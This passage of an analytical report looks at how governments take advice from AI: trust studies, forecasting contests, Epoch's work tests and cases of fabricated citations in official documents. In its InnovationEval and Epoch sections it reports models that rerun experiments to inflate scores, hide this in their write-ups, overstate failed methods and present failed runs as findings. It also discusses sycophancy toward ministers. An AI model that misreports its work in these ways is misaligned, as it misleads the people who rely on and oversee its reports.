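Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance rose from 38.2% in the control group to 53.3% in the group with abstentions. Among the other 340, it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. The two effects nearly cancel across the whole sample, so reporting only the average would have suggested that abstention made no difference.

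Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise to mental effort. In their account, people who trust their own judgement have to reconcile it with every recommendation, so fewer recommendations mean less work. The study's design complicates this explanation. When the AI abstained for one group, it recommended one of two equally sound options to the control group, even to participants who had already chosen the other. Some confident people may have stopped listening because the AI had contradicted a good choice for no benefit. Refusing to switch was also not always a mistake, because each question had two sound answers.

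A computer had picked the abstentions at random, so they were unrelated to the quality of the AI's advice, yet the confident participants became more receptive to the AI. Their higher acceptance did no harm because all the advice was correct, but people might respond in the same way to a worse system that abstained as often.

The film and finance experiments can't show whether people can tell good advice from bad, because nearly all the advice was wrong in one and all of it was right in the other. Someone who accepts 90% of all advice, whatever its quality, would look gullible in the experiment with mostly wrong advice and sensible in the other. To test whether people can tell the difference, a researcher has to mix good and bad advice and report separately how much of each they accept.

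High trust does not always change behaviour either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much real money to donate after a discussion with a chatbot, a discussion with another person or no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three conditions.

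These results suggest that people follow bad advice most readily on questions of fact they know little about, as with the turtle's colour, and reject good advice when they already hold a view and consider themselves competent. A minister may make both errors at the same meeting, accepting a wrong estimate of the reproduction number because it is unfamiliar, and dismissing a sound estimate of how many people will obey a lockdown because judging the public is part of a politician's job.

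### What people have to answer for

Much of the research on accountability and machine advice comes from aviation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for the US space agency NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

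The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Researchers call these misses omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors by obeying an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student obeyed none.

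The students with the aid still did better overall, giving 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it. They gained about 11 responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the advantage would have disappeared once it failed on about a fifth of events. They might have trusted a worse aid less, although they obeyed most of this one's wrong instructions even though they thought it gave correct instructions only 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

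Lack of attention explains part of this. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. It found this problem in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Experts who reject advice they have read can therefore miss a fault in a system they have stopped watching.

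Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a similar task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) but varied what participants would have to justify afterwards. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Having to answer for other aspects of the task did not reduce these errors. On this evidence, a civil servant whose superiors ask only whether the briefing arrived on time has little reason to check the AI's work more carefully.

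The results for professional pilots were less clear. In an experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in 1998, telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a simulator. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The instruction may have added little because professional pilots are already accountable for their flying.

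The payments in the film experiments are weaker evidence about accountability because nobody asked the participants to explain their answers. They faced a consequence, but not what Bovens calls a forum. The payments were also trivial, and Marcoccia and colleagues do not know whether a threat to someone's reputation would have a larger effect.

The organisers of a ten-month forecasting tournament randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be held accountable for their accuracy, their method, both or neither. Accountability for accuracy improved forecasts more than accountability for method did, and the difference grew over time. However, forecasters accountable for their method were better at sharing what they knew, which made other people more accurate. The tournament did not test machine advice, and its questions were resolved within months, whereas the UK Inquiry published its findings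 on the decisions of March 2020 more than five years later, long after Boris Johnson had left office.

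## Tests of AI systems as forecasters and analysts

How far officials should defer to an AI advisor depends on how often it is right and whether its stated confidence matches that record. Researchers test this in two main ways. In forecasting contests, they collect probabilities from AI systems and compare them with what happens, much as the Covid forecast hubs did with epidemic models. In other tests, they give a system a professional task and have experts grade the result. In 2026 the best systems did about as well as skilled people in the contests but fell short of a professional standard on the tasks.

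### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time. Someone who always says 70% will have an average squared error, or Brier score, of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. Someone who always says 95% will average about 0.27, and someone who has no idea and always says 50% will score 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident forecaster does worse than the one who has no idea, despite being right that the events are likely.

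In general, if the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the second from misstating the event's probability. The second term is a square, so in the example a forecast of 75% adds only 0.0025, while a forecast of 95% adds 0.0625.

Evaluators have to check calibration separately from the average score, because a forecaster can do well on either measure without doing well on the other. Suppose half of the events have a 90% chance of happening and half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who always says 70% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. One who can tell the two kinds of event apart, and says 90% or 50% accordingly, is just as well calibrated but scores 0.17.

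*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the language model GPT-4.5 had an average score of 0.101 on a public benchmark, where lower is better, against 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record. These averages don't show whether overconfidence caused the gap. A forecaster would lose the same 0.02 by saying 84% for events that happen 70% of the time, but the model could also have lost it without being overconfident, if its forecasts were based on less knowledge than the superforecasters' were.

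### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI systems with professional forecasters since 2024. The AI systems are bots, programs that gather news on a question, pass it to one or more language models and submit a probability. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions on subjects that included politics, the economy and pandemics. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and their forecasts were hidden from the bots. The organisers then combined the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another.

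Metaculus compares the teams with a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals gave 80% to an event that happened, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −0.26 would mean they gave it 79.8%.

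| Round | Bot team's average score | Could chance explain the professionals' lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | No |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | Yes |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | No |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | No |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Yes |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer figures. The gap between the professional and bot teams nearly disappeared within a year, after four rounds with no clear trend. The teams may still not be equal, because the 95% interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest advantage for the professionals or a small one for the bots. In the spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. Individual professionals also remained ahead of most individual bots, and in the summer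 four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In the spring Cup, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot led the summer Cup on 20 August 2026, with people second and third. De Neufville works with a company that enters bots in such contests. AI systems finished in the top two places, and the news agency AFP reported that no AI had won the Cup before. Winning a contest with hundreds of entrants takes luck as well as skill, so the comparison between the teams is better evidence than the Cup.

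These winning systems differ from the chatbot an official would open. The spring round's best bot, according to its maker, runs several searches in parallel, uses more than one model and combines repeated runs. Metaculus entered 65 simpler bots, which all used the same prompt with different models. The prompt included instructions to consider how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome could come about. For the first time in the series, none of these bots reached the top ten, and only one reached the top 20. Some of the models were already several months old, so newer ones may do better with the same prompt. But most officials will prompt a chatbot less carefully than Metaculus did.

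### When the answer is already in the market

A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, and entrants can see that price.

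*The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, compared 527 entrants with a forecaster who repeats the market price. It found that 442 did worse and none demonstrably did better. The superforecasters and the leading AI system, Cassi, both scored slightly above the price, but chance could explain the difference. This undermines the human record on these questions as much as the AI record. It also matters for governments because they may need forecasts on questions with no betting market, such as the effect of closing schools in one region, or with no well-informed price, as in the first weeks of an epidemic.

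Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI system anchored to markets will move whenever they do, even when the news behind the movement is unimportant. In one episode it describes, superforecasters were right to barely change their forecasts because the US central bank had given no real signal. One episode can't establish a general advantage. The paper also says that the professionals on Metaculus have led every round "by a large margin", which was true in mid-2025 but not in either round of 2026. Its stronger objection is that contest questions have to be short-term, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for several years ahead.

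### Work that an expert has to grade

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. In an October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a checklist of what they would expect from an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of it on average. They still consider this a failure, because a manager would reject or send back every piece of that work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

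GPT-6 Astra made one error that is especially relevant to policy. While running a small experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An analyst would make the same mistake by concluding that an epidemic was shrinking when reported infections had fallen because of a laboratory backlog. An official who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error, because the calculation would be correct.

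A second round in November tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A ministry that chose between them by the index would have missed this 17-point difference. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to rely on a model to review its own advice.

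These results depend on a standard set by Epoch's staff that includes matters of house style, and other employers might accept work that Epoch would reject. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, which is part of the reason no model passed any task. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month.

### Write-ups that overstated the results

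Another Epoch project, InnovationEval, shows how a model reports work that has gone badly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after adjusting for time. Fable 5's method did not help.

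The write-ups implied success. Both models had repeatedly run almost identical training sessions, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be 1.5 points above the method's true level. Both models' transcripts include reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up did not mention Sol's reruns at all.

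Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length and barely acknowledged the older work behind them. They misled readers by omitting that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both, though Owen and Bye note that the accounts weren't directly untrue.

Giving models the answer did not fully solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data, but it did not mention where the idea came from. An official who received a policy proposal without its source would not know that another country had already tried it, or where to look for the results.

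InnovationEval used one invention and a handful of models, so it cannot show how often models oversell their work. The two case studies in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* give its findings some support. In these studies, AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps without supervision, tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

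### Which kind of test resembles policy advice

Some of the questions a government wants answered are forecasting questions with a date and a clear answer, such as "Will more than 3,000 people a day be in hospital by 1 March?" The Metaculus results are good evidence that a well-built system can help with these. But someone has to think of the question first, as the UK's slowness to model lockdowns in March 2020 showed. Contests don't test this, because the organisers choose the questions and define what counts as an answer.

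Advice on a decision also has to compare options, and no forecasting contest can score predictions about the options a government rejects. The analyst has to choose the comparison, notice which data are unreliable and decide which findings the minister needs to hear. Epoch's graders found the models weakest at these tasks. Advice to governments is also harder to grade than the work Epoch tested. Epoch's staff could judge that work quickly because they do it themselves, whereas experts were still arguing about the UK's first lockdown almost six years later.

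The resemblance is partial, because inventing a training method is harder than most policy work, which usually consists of finding and weighing existing evidence. A model's failure to match a new invention is therefore weak evidence about whether it can summarise the research on school closures. The misleading write-ups are more relevant, because an official depends on the adviser's account of how strong the evidence is.

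Tests of ordinary office work do not fill the gap. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect systems with higher scores to be more useful, but do not expect the scores to show that a system can do a whole job. The test of six commercial models on Romanian legislative proposals used material closer to what a ministry handles. But a bill has no correct answer that becomes known on a set date, as a contest question does, so the test's graders face the same difficulty as the experts who judge a government's advisers.

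### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues (2026) trace part of models' overconfidence to how developers grade them. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, more than an abstention. Developers who train or select models for high scores on such tests will favour models that guess.

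Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 400, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 40 right. If only correct answers count, the second ranks higher, 640 to 600, although it gave 360 wrong answers and the first gave none. A penalty for errors can reverse the order. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model that abstains still scores 600 and the one that guesses scores −440. Choosing t means deciding how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which will differ between drafting a speech and estimating the fatality rate of a new virus.

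Forecasting contests avoid the basic problem because their scoring penalizes false certainty, but they can still discourage abstention. Metaculus ranks bots by total score so that a bot can't win by getting lucky on a few questions. One bot whose average score was good enough for the top five came 41st because it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions. The rule is reasonable for a contest, but an advisor that answers only when it knows something would rank as mediocre under it.

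The argument about grading explains confident guesses better than it explains the InnovationEval write-ups, which left out the models' own evidence that their methods did not work. Allowing the models to answer "I don't know" would not have been enough, because the write-ups needed to report that the methods had failed.

### Asking several models

An official who doubts one model can ask others but, as with epidemic models, this helps less if they share errors. If n forecasters have errors of equal variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

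σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging ten forecasters' estimates reduces the typical error by 68% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 20% if the correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, adding a hundred more forecasters would hardly reduce the error further.

AI systems can make the same errors because they share models and information. Many bots call the same few commercial models and use the same news services, and systems on ForecastBench receive the same market prices. The maker of the best open-source bot in Metaculus's spring round added xAI's model Grok partly because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models.

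The Metaculus results suggest that the best bots' errors partly cancel when their forecasts are combined. In the spring, the leading bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Combining forecasts also apparently helped the bots more than it helped the professionals. The ten professionals averaged about 23 points each and the eight best-placed members of the bot team averaged about 18, yet the two teams finished only 1.25 points apart. This comparison is rough because some bots skipped questions.

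Performance worsened when teams grew beyond about ten bots, and in the summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Weak members may explain this as well as shared errors do, since the organisers added the most skilled bots first. Either explanation gives officials a reason to choose a few good systems that differ from one another, and not to treat agreement among many chatbots as strong evidence.

### Questions from someone who wants a particular answer

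Unlike the organisers of forecasting contests, ministers often prefer a particular answer to their questions, and the wording may reveal that preference. An AI system may then tell them what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. The model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did this with its users.

This could make a system's forecasts less accurate. Suppose a winter wave has a 70% chance of filling the hospitals, and a system gives 70% when the question is neutral. If it gives 50% to a minister who writes that the government hopes to avoid restrictions, its expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25, the same as for someone who knows nothing and answers 50%. Its record in the contests would not reveal the problem, because nobody there expressed such a hope.

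An evaluator can measure how much an official's stated hopes change a system's forecast without waiting for the outcome. The evaluator gives the system the same question and evidence several times in each of two versions, one from an official who hopes for restrictions and one from an official who hopes to avoid them. If the average answers are 85% and 50%, the 35-point difference comes from the wording. At least one official is getting a badly wrong number, even if nobody yet knows which.

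## AI in government advice so far, and the rules that apply

Unlike evaluators of AI systems, people outside a government seldom know which system produced an answer or what it was asked. The public record consists mostly of replies to information requests, remarks in interviews and documents in which somebody noticed a mistake. In these sources, ministers and officials mainly use AI to draft text and summarise documents. AI forecasts and recommendations are harder to find, although a minister who asks a chatbot for a second opinion is seeking something close to a recommendation.

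### Ministers and their chatbots

In March 2025 New Scientist published ChatGPT conversations, obtained under freedom-of-information law, that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had held in his official capacity. Kyle had asked ChatGPT to explain terms such as "quantum", suggest podcasts he should appear on, and explain why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons for the slow adoption. Kyle's department said he used the tool but that it did not replace officials' advice. That may well be true, but a list like this can set the agenda for a minister's next meeting with officials without their knowing where it came from.

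Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He asked what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said he did not share sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Asking for the opposite view is a sensible precaution, because language models tend to favour whatever the user already thinks. But Swedes can't tell from the interview whether any answer changed a decision.

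In November 2026 a train passenger photographed an aide to Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, apparently consulting ChatGPT before Burnham addressed Welsh Labour in Cardiff. According to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026), the government said the aide had wanted comments on an existing draft and that the final speech contained none of the chatbot's suggestions. The government did not say who wrote the draft. The Mail on Sunday, which published the photographs, said the aide wanted ideas for making the speech more emotive. Little was at stake, but no one could establish what the chatbot contributed without seeing the conversation and the successive drafts.

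### The UK's tools for officials

The UK government has also built its own set of tools, called Humphrey, which it announced in January 2025. One tool, Redbox, summarises documents and drafts briefings. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Will AI replace policymakers* mentions it as an example of AI that can generate preliminary text for policy documents. Another, Consult, sorts replies to public consultations into themes. Parlex searches parliamentary debates, partly to help officials anticipate how MPs will react to a proposal, which is the closest any of these tools comes to forecasting.

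Officials can check a tool like Consult by sorting the same replies themselves. The Scottish Government did so with about 2,000 replies to a consultation on cosmetic procedures, and the UK government reported that the results were nearly identical. This is good evidence that the tool sorts replies well, but it does not help a minister judge which objection is right, since one reply from a surgeon may deserve more attention than a theme that appears in 500 others.

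Ministers want officials to use AI more. To save energy and money, government guidance in autumn 2026 advised civil servants to use AI only when necessary, choose smaller models, and consider whether a spreadsheet or search engine could do the job. Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had the guidance rewritten within about a week because it did not reflect the government's ambitions. The new version dropped this advice, which would have limited how much AI text officials had to check. Under it, officials must check AI output for inaccuracy and bias, and are responsible for any content or decisions they make with it.

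Laura Gilbert, who directed the Incubator for AI at 10 Downing Street and now heads AI for government at the Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford, makes a fuller argument for AI in policymaking. In an interview with Rutkowska, in *How to cut through the AI hype and build real solutions*, she said the way to win over sceptics was to start from the problem and not the technology. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) says the problem is that governments often make policy badly. More than once in Downing Street, she watched "four blokes from the same school" produce a policy overnight to be announced the next morning. When policies fail, she argues, it is almost always because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed the flaws.

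Her main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in England and Wales that began in 2014. The Ministry of Justice ran no pilot before handing low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies, which it paid partly by results. Data on reoffending take two years to arrive and cannot be attributed to any one company, so the ministry was paying for a result it could not adequately measure. It had forecast an economic benefit of £10.4 billion. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who reoffended committed 22% more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

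Gilbert is right that AI advice should be compared with the advice ministers actually get, not with an ideal. But her example suggests a limit to what AI could have achieved. Probation staff objected to the reform, and a parliamentary committee warned in 2016 that the payment model could not work. The ministry had heard the objection, and would probably have ignored it from a chatbot too.

An AI tool might help more in the overnight meeting. Gilbert describes how a minister's misunderstanding can go uncorrected there because nobody in the room has the standing or incentive to speak up. A chatbot has no career to protect, but whether it corrects the minister may still depend on how someone phrases the question.

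Her other example is a 2022 order that prison staff stop calling prisoners "residents". She says a good process would have included finding the research on how labels affect reoffending, weighing it and acknowledging its limits. Language models can do much of that work quickly, but the best-known failures of AI in government have occurred in the same work.

### Deloitte's report for Australia

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte, which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The report reviewed the rules and software the government uses to automatically penalise welfare recipients who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Some people lose payments under this system, so the department needed to know whether it was lawful.

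Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found about 20 errors in the report. It cited a nonexistent book and attributed it to a colleague of his, a professor of constitutional law. Rudge knew her work and had never heard of the book, whose supposed subject was outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, which Rudge considered more serious because it misstated the law to a government that was relying on the report.

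The Australian Financial Review published his findings in August. In October the department posted a corrected version, in which Deloitte first disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The department had licensed the tool and hosted it on its own system. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee but did not publicly attribute the errors to AI. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

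Rudge noticed that the corrected version of the report sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones. He inferred that the claims in the text had not been based on any particular source. If he is right, the new references made the report look better supported even though no one had reconsidered its claims.

Deloitte was accountable to its client, which could withhold money, but the people whose payments were at stake had no part in the settlement. Some senators wanted a full refund, and one suggested that departments might do better with a ChatGPT subscription than a consultancy. In November, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described another Deloitte report, on a Canadian province's shortage of nurses and doctors, that attributed several nonexistent studies to real researchers.

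### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On 22 May 2025 a US presidential commission chaired by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, published an assessment of chronic disease in children. It covered diet, chemicals, screen time and what the commission called overmedication, and had more than 500 footnotes. A week later NOTUS, a news site in Washington, reported that at least seven of the cited studies did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist whom the assessment listed as lead author of a paper on adolescent anxiety, told NOTUS she had not written it. Other researchers said the commission had misdescribed studies that did exist.

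The Washington Post then found that some of the web links contained markers that OpenAI's software attaches to references. These markers are strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT or a similar product, but they do not show how much of the text it produced. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, attributed the problem to "formatting issues" and referred questions about AI to Kennedy's department. The department called the errors minor and said the substance was unchanged. The White House replaced the file the same day, and NOTUS found new errors in the replacement.

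No named official took responsibility for the references. In September the commission published a strategy based on the assessment. The Australian department had recovered some money from a supplier, but the American commission had written its own report, and the people who could have demanded a better explanation worked for the same administration.

### Policy documents in South Africa

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's communications department published a draft national policy on AI for public comment. On 24 April the organisation Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft. The next day News24, a news outlet, reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He formalised the withdrawal in a government notice dated 12 June (ITWeb, 2026).

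A parliamentary committee questioned Malatsi and his officials in May, as Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* describes in detail. The department had suspended two officials, who later acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the policy document without disclosing it. The director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish. When asked by the committee's chair, she would not confirm that the false references had come from it, because the investigation was still under way.

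Committee members asked whether two people could be the whole explanation when the draft had passed through several stages of review. Malatsi accepted that they could not, and said the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". When asked, in effect, whether the government had the expertise to lead AI policy, he said it did not. He appointed seven unpaid experts to examine the evidence and references in the next draft, which officials will still write. Public consultation is now due in January 2027, nine months later than planned.

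The same week in April, South Africa's immigration ministry, the Department of Home Affairs, found a much larger problem. News24 counted 102 false or untraceable references out of 148 in a white paper on citizenship and immigration, according to Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026). The cabinet had recently approved the white paper. The ministry announced in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* that it had suspended two senior officials and appointed two law firms.

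The ministry said in its defence that the text never cited the references, which formed a separate list at the end. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, the ministry withdrew the list, maintained that its policy positions were unaffected, and ordered a review of policy documents produced since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The defence may be true, but it raises the same question as Rudge's inference about the Australian report. If ministers can remove the whole list without changing the policy, the list was not the evidence for it, and someone still has to explain what evidence the policy was based on.

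### The banned football fans

The British case is closer to AI advice in the ordinary sense, because false output from an AI system became part of the evidence for a recommendation. Birmingham barred supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025 after West Midlands Police advised the city's Safety Advisory Group on whether they should attend. The police report cited intelligence about trouble linked to a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

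Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force had used AI, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. He and a colleague told MPs that an invented match in the evidence for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans came from a Google search. Guildford later corrected this in a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee. The match had come from Microsoft's Copilot, and he offered a "profound apology", according to Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*.

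The committee had the powers and time to press the matter. At a single hearing, its members put more than 200 questions to police and council leaders (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reviewed recordings and papers from the force's planning meetings and spoke to Dutch commanders who had policed an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. Guildford lost his job. In February 2026, the committee found that Copilot had led to further inaccurate evidence (Harris, *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, 2026).

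This is the fullest example of accountability among the known cases. A forum questioned a named person, who gave a wrong answer, corrected it and faced a consequence. But all this happened after the match, so it could not help the fans the city had excluded. The wrong answer also shows that a senior officer may not know where a fact in his own force's advice came from.

### A court examines the footnotes

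In August 2026 the US District Court (2026) in Washington considered new conditions that the US health department had attached to grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. Applicants had to teach "body literacy", meaning how a healthy body works. The department's notices cited studies in support. According to a declaration in the case, nobody could find five of the seven articles as cited. Two seemed to be completely made up, and three had titles like those of real articles in other journals. Judge Christopher Cooper called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he did not decide whether anyone had used AI.

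He did not need to, because US administrative law requires an agency to act reasonably and explain its decision, whatever tools its staff used. The law that funds the programme required some grants to go to projects that repeat methods already proven effective, but the department itself had noted that there were almost no standards for body literacy. The judge also found that the department used vague terms in the notices, ignored contrary evidence and abandoned earlier policies without acknowledging the change. It would probably have lost this stage of the case even if all its references had been accurate. The judge discussed the false references in part of one paragraph, but news reports gave them much more prominence. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) described the ruling as one about studies that appear not to exist.

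At the hearing, the government's lawyer tried to soften the conditions by saying that not all programmes had to cover body literacy. The judge refused to consider this, because a court may review only the reasons an agency gave when it made its decision. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) blocked the new policy until a final ruling but granted only part of what the plaintiffs wanted. It did not require the department to restore the grants it had already cancelled.

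Kennedy's department had called the errors in the 2025 report minor. Any checks it introduced afterwards did not stop the same kind of error from appearing in documents used to decide who gets public money.

### Which errors come to light

False references dominate these cases partly because they are easy to find. Anyone can search for a title online, and a journalist can call the supposed author. Officials could have done the same before publication. If 102 of 148 references are false, someone who checks three at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one false one. The South African AI policy had six false references in 67, so checking ten at random would have given a 64% chance. Checking all 67 at five minutes each would have taken less than six hours.

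Random checks work less well when false references are rare. The American health report had seven among about 520, so ten checks would have had about a 13% chance of finding at least one, and 50 checks about a 50% chance. A department that publishes a long list has to check every reference. Software can help, because confirming that an article exists does not require judgement.

A real reference may also fail to support the claim, and a checker has to read the article to find that out. A checker needs still more knowledge to notice that a summary omits the best study on the other side, or that an analysis compares the wrong options. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra presented failed runs as a finding, a mistake that no check of its references would have caught. A similar error in a ministry's briefing would probably never be reported in a newspaper.

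The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how often AI misleads governments. It leaves out bad judgement that nobody recognised and all the uses that went well, since correct summaries don't get reported. It also doesn't show whether AI makes advice worse than it would otherwise be, since officials misread studies long before chatbots existed. In the known cases, several governments published documents without confirming that the sources existed, and reviewers at each stage apparently assumed someone else had checked.

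### American rules: "principal basis"

None of the main American, European and British rules forbids a minister from taking advice from AI. They differ in when they impose extra duties and on whom.

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide for human oversight and appeals. The definition applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid these duties by having an official sign the final document.

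Advice can clearly count under that wording. If a health agency closed schools mainly because an AI system had projected that hospitals would overflow, the projection would be a principal basis for a decision about safety. The test is harder to apply when AI contributes at several points. Suppose an assistant uses a chatbot to summarise 40 submissions, an adviser uses it to turn the summary into three options, and the head of the agency chooses one. AI has shaped everything the decision-maker saw, but the agency could argue that the principal basis was the adviser's paper. The grant notices raise a similar difficulty, because if a chatbot supplied references for a requirement that officials had already chosen, its output was not the basis for the requirement.

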